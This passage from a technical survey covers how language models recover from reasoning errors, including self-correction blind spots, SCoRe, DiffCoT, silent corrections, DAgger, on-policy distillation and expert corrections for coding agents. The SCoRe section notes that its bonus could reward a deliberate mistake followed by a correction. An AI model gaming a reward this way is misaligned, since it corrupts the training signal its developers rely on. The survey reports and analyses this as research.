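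Tsui then tested whether models correct an error less readily when it is their own. The same wrong statement appeared either in a user's message or at the start of the model's answer. When a user asserted that 1 + 1 is 3, one model replied that it is 2. When its own answer began that way, it stopped there. Tsui measures the difference as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after its own error}}{\text{accuracy after the user's error}}$$

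A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its accuracy falls when it has to recover from its own error rather than a user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 60% of the time after a user's error and 21% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 models without thinking was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut this by 89.3%, so the models could often correct the error but didn't attempt to without the added word. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 reasoning chains that included corrections cut its blind spot by 76%. The improvement extended to mathematics, although nearly all of the chains were about other subjects.

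These errors were planted, and many were easy to see. Tsui also showed the models errors that models had made and left uncorrected, presenting them as a user's work. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these. A habit of saying "wait" can't help a model correct a mistake it can't detect.

### A controlled study of training on mistakes

Ye and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on computer-generated word problems. Each problem asks for a quantity, such as the number of backpacks in a school, that depends on several others, and the solution works out one quantity per sentence. The most common mistake is to start on a quantity before the ones it depends on are known. The researchers inserted these mistakes into the solutions, each followed by a marker meaning "go back" and then the right step.

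Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so those with more mistakes in their training data had fewer problems in it. The training problems needed at most 15 operations, and the table gives accuracy on problems that needed 23.

| Chance of a false start at each step | Facts before question | Question before facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.7% | 78.3% |
| 5% | 83.9% | 78.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 88.3% |
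| 50% | 93.6% | 94.5% |

Training on mistakes didn't make the models error-prone. At a mistake rate of 20%, the right step still comes next 80% of the time in the training data, so a model that favors probable steps will write it. Models trained at that rate backtracked fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average.

The researchers also took a model trained on flawless solutions and rewound it whenever a detector found a mistake. The detector was right 99% of the time, but accuracy rose only from 78% to about 80%. Rewinding gives the model another random try at the same step but doesn't make that try more likely to be correct.

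Shen and colleagues attribute the lack of recovery to fine-tuning that weights all tokens equally, and argue that training should give more weight to tokens that correct an error. Ye and colleagues' models learned to recover with equal weights, so in that setting the lack of correction examples in the training data was the larger problem.

The timing of corrections in training also mattered. When a model had first learned only from flawless solutions, Ye and colleagues couldn't teach it to correct mistakes with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small number of parameters. Retraining the whole model worked but took as much computation as the original training. Tsui succeeded with LoRA on Llama, perhaps because its training text already included some corrections.

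The mistakes in this study were unusually easy to undo because the model withdrew each false start before calculating anything, so no later step depended on it. The study doesn't cover harder cases, such as a wrong subtotal that ten later lines already include. Inserting a random later step from the same solution as the "mistake" worked nearly as well as inserting a real one, so a program could easily produce this kind of data from people's polished solutions without analyzing their content.

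In *Shape of Thought* (2025), a small model did about as well when 25% of the chains in its training data were completely flawed as it did with correct human ones, then steadily worse as the share rose. This shows that the model could tolerate some bad examples, but not that it learned to recover from mistakes, since none of the flawed chains included a correction.

### Repairing someone else's mistakes

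Training a model on recorded corrections brings back exposure bias, because each correction repairs a particular mistake and the model will make different ones. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind demonstrated this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They collected wrong solutions to mathematics problems from Gemini 1.5 Flash, paired them with correct ones, and trained the model to write the correct solution after the wrong one. The model became better at correcting attempts recorded before training, even on new problems, but worse at correcting the attempts it wrote after training.

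A programming test with another Gemini model gave a similar result. Training on recorded pairs raised the model's success rate at repairing another model's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%. Yet when the trained model reviewed its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

SCoRe has the model practice on its own attempts. The model answers a problem, reads an instruction saying that there might be an error, and answers again. Reinforcement learning then rewards right answers. This removes the mismatch, but a model can score just as well by perfecting its first answer and never changing it, which is what happened with ordinary reinforcement learning.

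SCoRe therefore begins by rewarding only the second answer, while keeping the first close to what the original model would have written. A later stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Correcting a wrong answer adds an extra α to the reward, and changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts α. If α is above 1, a deliberate mistake followed by a correction gets a higher total reward (1 + α) than two right answers (2). The model doesn't seem to have learned to do this, since its first answers improved. The table shows the results on MATH, a set of competition problems.

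| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Recorded pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Kumar and colleagues describe this as the first significantly positive result for a model correcting itself without outside help. Most of the change came from the model replacing fewer right answers with wrong ones. It corrected only 14.5% of its wrong first answers.

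Training a model on its own mistakes may not be enough if it still only imitates the corrections. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, cut off Qwen3 models' reasoning chains at an error and trained the models on a teacher's verified corrections from that point. The models got better at predicting such corrections on new questions, but they recovered from errors less often than models given standard training. The pilot is weak evidence against the approach because it had only 20 to 25 test questions per model, and the models already solved about 90% of them before this training.

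### Later training for self-correction

Much of the later progress came from thinking models, because training on results lets them reconsider earlier steps and start again any number of times within one chain. Tsui found little or no blind spot in them. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that thinking models recovered from 40.8% of detected failures on MATH-500, compared with 17.8% for models that only follow instructions. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reading, the thinking models recovered less often.

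*Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) plants one calculation or reasoning error at the start of some reasoning chains and rewards the model for how it continues. The model practices generating its own recovery, though from errors it did not make itself.

Reconsidering still makes some answers worse. *Long Listening Thoughts* (2026) examines 1,132 answers in which a model paused to reconsider a question about an audio recording. Reconsidering changed 8.7% of these answers from wrong to right and 4.9% from right to wrong. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) mentions that, under some conditions, further refinement also worsened the output of ReVISE, a 2025 method that trains a model to verify its own answers.

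### Rewriting earlier steps

An ordinary language model can add a correction, but it can't remove the mistake from its chain of reasoning. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DIFFCOT*, trained models to revise earlier steps while writing later ones. The idea comes from diffusion models, which make an image by starting with random noise and cleaning it up over many rounds. In DiffCoT, a "noisy" step is a poor version of a reasoning step.

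To make the training data, a search program writes several candidates for each step and ranks them by a reward, such as how often they lead to the right answer. The model then receives chains whose latest steps are poor candidates and learns to prefer better versions of those steps, along with a good next step. In use, the model rewrites a window of its most recent steps each time it adds another, and leaves earlier steps unchanged.

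In one problem, Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute. When the download is 40% complete, her computer takes 20 minutes to restart, and she has to start the download over. The model first wrote that 120 GB remained. While writing the next step, it replaced that line with the 100 minutes needed for a full download, which leads to the correct total of 160 minutes.

On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, DiffCoT raised the accuracy of four models by 1.9 to 5.9 percentage points over ordinary step-by-step answers. On the hardest problems in MATH, it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 4.9% to 14.9%, while the best rival method reached 7.1%. DiffCoT came first in 25 of 28 comparisons. It did worst with Llama3-8B on the easiest MATH problems, where accuracy fell from 43.3% to 39.3%.

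Training on flawed earlier steps produced some of the gain, even without a longer window for revision. With a window of one step, Qwen3-4B scored 87.3% on GSM8K, compared with 84.7% for ordinary answers and 88.5% for the full method. A window covering the whole chain cut the score to 80.0%, perhaps because constant rewriting disrupts the order of the argument.

In a direct test of recovery, Cao, Lin and colleagues replaced some steps in the first half of a chain with weaker ones. Their method, DiffCoT, reached the right answer more often than a rival method at every level of damage. But its training data came from a different version of the model, so it may share the weakness that Kumar and colleagues found in recorded corrections. The experiments also used models that scored poorly without long thinking, and DiffCoT might help a model less if it already thinks at length.

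### Corrections that leave no trace

When DiffCoT replaces a bad step, the chain becomes more like polished human writing, and the next state may be more familiar to the model. A reader who sees only the finished chain can't tell that the model took a wrong turn.

Ordinary models can correct an error without mentioning it, leaving the wrong step in place. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 to find the perimeter. If the other sides are 5 and 12, the model gets the correct perimeter of 30, but anyone following its written steps would get 33. They consider such a chain partly useful, since a careful reader can see the inconsistency, but it doesn't explain how the model reached its answer.

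The ledger shows how this could happen without the model detecting the error. An imitator that always adds the amounts from the top might write 4,479 on line 12 by mistake and still write the correct 4,553 on line 13, because it never used the wrong subtotal. The sheet would then appear to show that 4,479 plus 56 is 4,553.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into models' thinking on GSM8K problems. DeepSeek-R1 models corrected the error silently in 55% to 78% of cases, ending their thinking with a wrong result but then giving the right answer. They corrected it openly in under 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected it openly in 42.7% of cases, and in 81.9% on the harder MATH500 problems. Silent correction persisted even when the question was hidden, so the researchers think the models detect the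 error internally instead of solving the problem again.

A model's internal activity can indicate errors that aren't apparent in its text. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on that activity. Given one correct chain and one wrong one, it identified the wrong one about 95% of the time. The models rated their confidence at 4.87 out of 5 for correct chains and 4.55 for wrong ones. Yuan and colleagues couldn't use the signal to repair the errors, but Phan and colleagues improved error detection by strengthening a related signal, so its practical value is unsettled.

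Silent corrections could also spread through training. If developers keep every chain with a right final answer, they will keep chains that contain silent corrections, and the next model trained on them will learn from steps that don't follow from the ones before.

### Which errors get repaired?

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took reasoning chains that had led three small models to correct answers, planted errors in them, and had the models continue. The table shows how often the models carried the error through to a wrong answer. MMLU tests knowledge of school and university subjects, and BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

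| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The DeepSeek model, which learned from a thinking model's chains, carried far fewer errors forward on the harder tests. For Gemma, changing a number led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on GSM8K but 64.5% of the time on hard multi-step arithmetic. Early errors did more damage than late ones. Human readers thought the BBH figures were too high, though they still found more errors carried forward there than on the other tests. The split between silent and open repairs is much less certain, because it depended heavily on the instructions given to the model that judged them.

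Voicing doubt seems to help a model recover. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found that thinking models usually recovered from disruptions inserted into their reasoning on problems they could already solve, often after a phrase such as "let me check". When another model paraphrased the reasoning so far without changing its content, these phrases became rarer and accuracy fell. Polished prose may therefore discourage checking even when it contains no mistake. Recovery could also more than triple the length of a chain, leaving the model with more of its own text to continue from.

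Models are worse at repairing mistakes that arise naturally than planted ones. Qiu and Agarwal restarted thinking Qwen3 models just after a verified error in a chain from the same model, and the models reached a valid solution in 48.5% to 66% of attempts. Errors that remain at the end of the thinking, after the model has had chances to notice them, are even harder to repair. In Phan and colleagues' tests without planted errors, the final answer was correct for only about 5% to 11% of the GSM8K chains that had gone wrong.

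The models in these studies reliably repair local slips in problems they can solve, especially when the question still contains what they need to recalculate. They more often carry forward early errors, errors in problems near the limit of their ability, and mistakes of their own that they can't recognize even when someone else points to the work. Models are likely to make more of these harder-to-repair errors on unsolved problems, so success on planted arithmetic errors is weak evidence that they would recover from them.

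## How does DAgger train an imitator on the states it reaches itself?

Recorded chains rarely show what to do after a mistake, and corrections of someone else's mistakes help an imitator less than corrections of its own. In DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, the imitator reaches the difficult states itself, and the expert says what to do in each one. Ross and colleagues designed it in 2011 for robots and games, and several current methods for training language models derive from it.

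### The algorithm

DAgger works in rounds:

1. Start with an empty dataset and any imitator at all.
2. At the beginning of round i, choose βᵢ, the share of steps that the expert will control.
3. Produce some chains of T steps. At each step, the expert takes control with probability βᵢ, and otherwise the imitator does.
4. For every state along the way, record the step that the expert would take there, no matter who was in control.
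5. Add these pairs of states and expert steps to the dataset.
6. Train a new imitator on the whole dataset, including the pairs from earlier rounds.
7. After N rounds, keep whichever imitator does best in validation runs.

The expert's control in step 3 only affects which states are visited. The training signal comes from step 4, where the expert labels every visited state.

Normally β₁ is 1, so the expert controls the whole first round, which is then ordinary behavior cloning. After that, the expert's share of control can halve each round (100%, 50%, 25% and so on) or drop straight to zero. A gradual decline can save effort, because early imitators make many mistakes that later ones won't, leading to states that soon become irrelevant.

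In the ledger example, the clerks' archive can serve as the first round, since clerks wrote every line of it. The imitator trained on it then fills in a new sheet alone. It writes 4,479 instead of 4,497 on line 12, adds 56 to get 4,535 on line 13, and carries the error to line 40.

A clerk goes down the sheet with the lower lines covered and notes what she would write at each point. For line 12 she notes 4,497, where the imitator wrote 4,535. At line 13 she sees the wrong subtotal above and notes that she would strike it out and correct it. The imitator's entries stay on the sheet, so at line 14 she sees two wrong subtotals and again notes a correction. The sheet yields 40 labels, and 28 of them show what to do when an earlier subtotal is wrong. Three rules fitted the archive equally well, but only one of them, checking the last subtotal first, fits the new labels.

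The retrained imitator still makes occasional mistakes, but now it strikes out the wrong figure and writes the right one. The result is a sheet with a correction on it, a state that appeared in neither the archive nor the previous round. Suppose the imitator then adds the next amount to the struck-out figure. The clerk labels that line too, and the next imitator learns to use the corrected figure. She couldn't have supplied this label a round earlier, because the imitator hadn't yet corrected anything.

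### What "no regret" means

Suppose a commuter picks a route every morning and learns about the traffic only afterwards. Her regret is her average travel time minus the average for the best single route over the same days, which she can identify only in hindsight. A method for choosing routes is "no-regret" if this difference shrinks to zero or below as the days go by, regardless of the traffic.

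In DAgger, picking a route corresponds to choosing an imitator for the next round, and the traffic corresponds to the states that come up. Let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the error of imitator π on the states from round i, and $\pi_i$ the imitator chosen for that round. The average regret after N rounds is

$$\gamma_N = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i) - \min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi)$$

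When the imitator has full control, $\ell_i(\pi_i)$ is its error on its own states, which is what a user cares about. The last term, which Ross and colleagues write as $\varepsilon_N$, is the error of the best single imitator on the states from all the rounds. The imitators' average error on their own states is therefore $\varepsilon_N + \gamma_N$, and the best of the N imitators does at least as well as that average.

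Training on all the data so far keeps regret low. If the imitators kept failing in their own states but a single imitator could have handled all of those states, that imitator would fit the growing dataset better, and training would move toward it.

The earlier bound for recoverable mistakes was uTε, where u limits the extra cost of one wrong step and ε is the error on the imitator's own states. Replacing ε with $\varepsilon_N + \gamma_N$ gives

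$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + uT\gamma_N$$

Under the assumptions of the proof, regret shrinks roughly as 1/N. With slightly more than uT rounds, the last term stays below a constant, so the total grows only in proportion to T. If u = 1, $\varepsilon_N$ = 1% and regret is exactly 1/N, the imitator's extra cost is at most 2 for 100-step chains with 100 rounds, and at most 3 for 200-step chains with 200 rounds. For the same increase in chain length, the T²ε bound for behavior cloning with a 1% error rate rises from 100 to 400.

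When the expert shares control with the imitator, the states come partly from the expert's actions. The guarantee still holds as long as the expert's average share of control falls to zero over the rounds.

Its other conditions are harder to meet with language models. The proof requires a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point, which suits simple linear models but not neural networks. It also requires about as many rounds as the chain has steps, with fresh expert labels in each round. Finally, $\varepsilon_N$ may not be small, because a model with too little capacity to handle both clean and messy states will keep making errors regardless of the number of rounds.

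### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger by training a linear controller to steer in the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a person as the expert. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. Each round added one lap of data, about 1,000 images labeled with the person's steering. Behavior cloning hadn't improved with more laps, because the training laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. With an older method of theirs, which picks at random among past controllers while driving, it still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

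The expert in Super Mario Bros. was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate what would happen next. The imitator received only features of the screen and chose which of four buttons to press. Under behavior cloning, Mario often got stuck against obstacles, because the planner always jumped from a good distance and its recordings contained no examples of standing against one. Under DAgger, Mario also got stuck at first, but the planner labeled those states with the actions for getting out, and the imitator eventually learned to escape.

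Stages were about 4,250 units long. Mario covered 3,030 units on average when the planner's share of control halved each round, and 2,980 when that share dropped to zero after the first round. Ross and colleagues suggest that without the planner's help, Mario spent much of the early rounds stuck in one place and produced thousands of nearly identical examples. Learning was much slower when the planner's share fell by only a tenth each round.

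The third task, reading handwritten words letter by letter, is the closest to writing text, since each guess feeds into the next. A model that read each letter separately got 82% right. Giving it the previous letter as well, always the correct one in training, raised accuracy to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%. The gain is modest, probably because a wrong guess affects only a small part of the input for the next letter.

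### When the label belongs to a different sentence

Scheduled sampling, a method from Bengio and colleagues, resembles DAgger in that it trains the model on a mixture of true words and the model's own, chosen by coin flip. But it keeps the original next word as the label even when the model's own words precede it, a weakness that Ranzato and colleagues pointed out.

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that this can teach the wrong thing even with unlimited data. His proof uses texts of two symbols. Suppose half of all texts are "bon voyage" and half are "happy birthday". If the training text is "bon voyage" and the coin replaces "bon" with the model's own first word, "happy", the label is still "voyage", so the model learns that "voyage" can follow "happy". If the coin substitutes the model's word half the time, the best-scoring model writes "voyage" after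 "happy" 25% of the time. If the model always sees its own words, the figure is 50%, and its second word no longer depends on its first.

Huszár concludes that scheduled sampling pushes a model toward learning which words are common at each position and ignoring the words that came before. Such a model might well recover from mistakes, but only because it ignores them. He suspects that the method did well on image captions partly because training stopped before the model reached this solution. One of Bengio and colleagues' comparisons also suggests that some of the gain had little to do with the model's mistakes. Substituting random dictionary words raised the caption score by 0.4 points, about a fifth of the improvement from substituting the model's own words.

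In DAgger, the expert would look at "happy" and supply "birthday". Such labels take a lot of work to produce for most writing, but some tasks provide them without extra work. In *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a program to find the two to four passages needed to answer a question. It searches in steps, each using the question plus every passage found so far, including wrong ones. Since the researchers knew which passages each question needed, the right label in any state was the earliest needed passage still missing.

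They tested three versions of the program on the same 3,403 states. The first had trained only on correct histories. The second had also trained on wrong turns, collected once before training. The third had trained on its own current histories, collected again before each pass through the data. The table shows how often each version found a missing passage at the next step.

| Wrong passages so far | Correct histories only | Histories collected once | Histories refreshed |
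|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 67.2% | 69.0% |
| One | 25.0% | 32.2% | 35.8% |
| Two or more | 14.5% | 25.1% | 29.2% |

Nearly all of the improvement came at steps that followed a mistake, as the theory of exposure bias predicts. Qiu and colleagues also tried training on correct histories with wrong passages inserted at random. This raised the share of questions for which the program ranked every needed passage in its top five from 44.6% to 47.9%. Training on the program's real histories raised it to 48.4% when they were collected once, and to 50.5% when they were refreshed as the program changed. Inserted errors therefore achieved about half the gain, and most of the rest came from refreshing the histories. They trained each version only once for these comparisons, so differences of about a point could be chance.

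### A teacher that scores every token

A stronger language model can also label any state, and far more cheaply than a person. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) had a student model write its own answers, which is what "on-policy" means here. At every token, a teacher model computed the probability of each possible next token, and the student adjusted its own probabilities toward the teacher's. The paper presents this as imitation learning with an expert who is available during training, and cites DAgger as the template.

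The students had 77 million to 800 million parameters, and the teacher had about 3 billion. The students had already gone through ordinary training, because a teacher can give little useful feedback on incoherent text. Averaged over the student sizes, the method's gain over the starting model was 2.1 times that of ordinary distillation in summarizing news, 1.7 times in translation and 1.9 times in school arithmetic.

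Many later versions score only the token that the student actually wrote. The penalty is

$$\log p_{\text{student}} - \log p_{\text{teacher}}$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 30% and the teacher gives it 0.1%, the penalty is ln 300, or about 5.7. If the two agree, it is zero. The average of this penalty over the student's own text is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. It penalizes the student for writing text that is improbable under the teacher, whereas ordinary training penalizes a model for giving human text a low probability. Huszár proposed the reverse measure in 2015 as the ideal one for natural-looking text, but considered it impractical because a collection of human texts assigns no probability to a sentence that isn't in it. A teacher model solves this problem by assigning a probability to any sentence the student writes.

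Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, shows what such scores look like on a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student solved it as pure arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher's scores penalized the tokens that began the misleading phrases but not the wrong final answer, which was entirely predictable from the reasoning before it. The scores therefore penalize the step that caused the error, provided the teacher detects it.

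*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that scoring only the student's token can lower the probability of a bad token without identifying a better one. If the student gives the teacher's preferred token almost no probability, training does little to raise that probability directly. Comparing the student's and teacher's probabilities for every possible token avoids this problem but takes more computation. DAgger avoids it too, because the expert supplies the right step.

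The method spread because it takes little compute. Thinking Machines Lab cites results from the developers of Qwen3, whose small model scored 55.0% on the AIME'24 mathematics problems after learning from a teacher's recorded chains of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised that score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation raised it from the same 55.0% to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours.

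By 2026, developers were also using it to merge several specialized models into one. The student attempts a task, and the specialist for that kind of task scores the attempt. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes five specialists, including ones for terminal use and web coding, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two, one for agentic work and one for helpful and safe conversation. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), DeepSeek and NVIDIA have also merged models this way. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which merges twelve specialists, gives exposure bias as the reason for not simply training the student on the specialists' recorded answers.

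### DAgger for software agents

An agent that repairs software may take dozens of turns to search files, run commands and edit code. If it looks in the wrong file early on, everything it reads afterwards differs from what an expert would have seen. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) applied DAgger to such agents almost unchanged. Before every turn, a weighted random draw decided whether the teacher or the student would act. On every turn, regardless of which one acted, the teacher supplied the action it would have taken, and the student trained on that action.

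The students were Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model specialized in coding. Training took five rounds of 512 tasks each. The table shows how many problems each student solved on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with tests that check the repairs.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
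| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Behavior cloning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger beat on-policy distillation, the strongest of the standard methods, by 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points for the two students. Those gaps amount to about 18 and 17 more repairs on the 466 problems that Li and colleagues could run, so luck may explain part of them. But DAgger also came first for both students on 100 held-out tasks from the training collection. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less informative because that method trained on only 293 tasks, while the others drew on 2,338.

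Li and colleagues think that on-policy distillation starts slowly because a weak student working alone soon goes off track, leaving the teacher to score hopeless attempts. In DAgger, the teacher takes some of the turns, which keeps returning the work to a point where the student can make progress, just as the planner kept freeing Mario when he got stuck. DAgger also needs only the teacher's actions, so the teacher can be a commercial model whose probabilities aren't available.

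To measure covariate shift, they let each 4B student work alone on 100 tasks and computed the average per-token gap between student and teacher, using the reverse divergence that on-policy distillation tries to reduce. With behavior cloning, the gap fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training went on. Apparently, the student was imitating the teacher less closely in its own states, even as it improved in the teacher's. With DAgger, the gap fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. After 3,000 training samples, DAgger had reached 0.10, while on-policy distillation was still near 0.126.

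However, the teacher kept most of the control throughout. Its share of the turns started at 100%, fell to 80% and then 60%, and stayed there for the remaining rounds. At 60%, the chance that the student takes any given five turns in a row is only about 1%. The student was therefore trained on few states that follow a long stretch of its own turns, though the results suggest that even short stretches are useful. The proof of low regret doesn't cover this version, because it assumes that the teacher's share goes to zero.

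### Letting the expert finish

In the Scale AI study *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave the student control for longer. The student starts a task, and the expert takes over at a randomly chosen turn, up to the thirtieth, and finishes it. The expert receives the student's history as if it were its own. In one run, the student failed to find a bug in 29 turns, and the expert then found it, fixed it and tested the repair.

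In a post accompanying *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer explains why textbook DAgger is awkward for such agents. DAgger collects single actions from the expert, and researchers can't run a software test on a single action. Each switch between models also requires processing the long history again. If the expert instead completes the task, the researchers can test the result and discard failures, and the models switch only once.

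The expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet for a 32-billion-parameter student and a smaller open model for a 7-billion-parameter one. Training on both these mixed runs and full expert runs worked better than training on either kind alone. On SWE-bench Verified, the larger student's solve rate was 4.6 percentage points higher after training on 961 of each than after training on 2,000 full expert runs, a relative gain of 13%.

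The student's steps in each mixed run gave the expert useful situations to respond to, but training the student to copy those steps removed most of the benefit. The best 32B model solved 40.0% of the problems after learning only from the expert's part of each run, but 31.8% when it also learned from the student's part. It had solved 31.2% beforehand. Lauffer and colleagues also had to remove runs in which an agent repeated an action three times or read files 20 times in a row, even if the final repair passed its tests. Leaving them in cut the 7B student's score on a related benchmark from 17% to 11%, below its starting point of 13.3%.

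Lauffer and colleagues measured drift separately in two students that had learned from Claude's recorded runs. They converted the history at each turn into a list of numbers representing its content, then calculated the distance between the students' histories and Claude's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and kept rising more slowly after that. Different samples of Claude's own runs stayed close to each other throughout, so the growing distance wasn't just normal variation between long runs. The distance includes harmless differences in approach as well as mistakes.

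This method lacks DAgger's guarantee too, because the states after the switch come from the expert. The student's part of each run goes out of date as training changes the student, unless researchers collect new runs.

In reinforcement learning, the student writes the whole chain and usually gets one score for the result. This requires a way to tell good results from bad ones, but no expert. The score doesn't show which step went wrong or keep the reasoning close to an expert's. The table compares reinforcement learning with the imitation methods.

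| Method | Who produces the states | Who supplies the signal | What the signal is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | Expert | Expert | The expert's next step |
| Scheduled sampling | Expert and imitator, mixed at random | Author of the original text | The original next word, even if it no longer fits |
| DAgger | Mostly the expert at first, then more and more the imitator | Expert | The step the expert would take in that state |
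| On-policy distillation | Imitator | Teacher model | A score for every token |
| On-policy expert corrections | Imitator, then expert after one switch | Expert, with tests to discard failures | The expert's steps after the switch |
| Reinforcement learning | Imitator | A test, a grader or a reward model | Usually one score for the whole chain |

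## Can an expert guide reasoning that no expert would have produced?

DAgger works only if the expert has a good answer in the states the imitator reaches. A clerk who finds a wrong subtotal knows what to do. It's less clear what a mathematician should write after three pages of muddled algebra, or what a language model trained on sound reasoning will write there. Such a state may be as unfamiliar to the expert as to the imitator.

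The recoverability number u already accounts for an expert who also gets lost when taking over after a wrong step. In that case, u is large and DAgger's guarantee is weak.

### Reversed exposure bias

On-policy distillation reduces the student's exposure bias, but the teacher then has to make predictions from text it would not have written. *Backtracking When It Strays* calls this problem reversed exposure bias.

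The researchers used two teachers, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, each paired with a 4-billion-parameter student already trained on that teacher's chains. The teacher assigned a high probability to each token in its own chains, while the student assigned a lower one. For tokens in the student's chains, the student consistently assigned higher probabilities than the teacher did. As the chains got longer, the teacher's next-token predictions after the student's text diverged more and more from its predictions after its own text.

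Neither result shows that the teacher's guidance was bad. When a model draws tokens according to its own probabilities, no other model can give those tokens a higher log probability on average. The student would therefore have been more confident than the teacher even if the teacher's advice had been excellent. The divergence could also grow without any mistakes by the student, because two chains on the same problem soon reach different points, and the predictions after them would differ even if the teacher had written both. Comparing independent chains by the same teacher would show how much of the growth comes from the student's mistakes.

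The paper also contains a mistaken proof that, after badly flawed text, a teacher predicts every next token with equal probability. The error is treating a rare state as one where every next step is improbable. The probabilities of the possible next steps add up to 1 however rare the state is, so the teacher can still strongly favor one of them.

### Can the teacher still reach the right answer?

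A more direct test is to let the teacher finish the student's chain and check the answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Meet Students Where They Are* with problems from five mathematics contests. They also retrained each teacher by rewarding it for reaching correct answers from the student's unfinished chains. The table shows the teachers' accuracy when they started from scratch and when they took over after 50% or 90% of a student's chain.

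| Teacher | From scratch | After 50% | After 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.0% | 28.9% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, retrained | 54.4% | 49.9% | 47.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 46.6% | 37.1% | 36.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, retrained | 49.1% | 43.4% | 43.8% |

Qwen3-4B, the teacher, lost more than half its accuracy when it had to continue a student's solution from the halfway point. The student was a base model that solved only 12.5% of the problems alone, so many of the starts the teacher was given were bad. But the retrained teacher did far better from the same starts, so many of them had a good continuation that the original teacher failed to find.

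Retraining made Qwen3-4B worse at solving problems from scratch but better as a teacher. After on-policy distillation, the retrained model's student solved 35.3% of the problems, compared with 31.5% for the original model's student. Correcting another model's attempt seems to be partly a separate skill from solving the problem.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test how well the teachers continued their own unfinished chains, so some of the drop could come from length or from the difficulty of starting in the middle. In *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a teacher finish student chains that had originally led to right answers and others that had led to wrong ones. The teacher's accuracy fell as it received more of a wrong chain but stayed level or rose as it received more of a right one, a difference that length alone can't explain.

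The teacher was the same model as the student, with a reference solution added to its prompt, so a difference in style is also an unlikely explanation. The mistakes misled the teacher even though it had access to a correct solution.

QwQ-32B, by contrast, escaped its student's loop on the problem about pairs of letters. A second example from Pipis and colleagues, counting eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, shows both a success and a failure within one chain. When the teacher took over at the student's first contradiction, it found the mistake immediately in all five attempts with greedy decoding. With some randomness, the teacher escaped in all 50 attempts, while the student escaped in 19 of 50.

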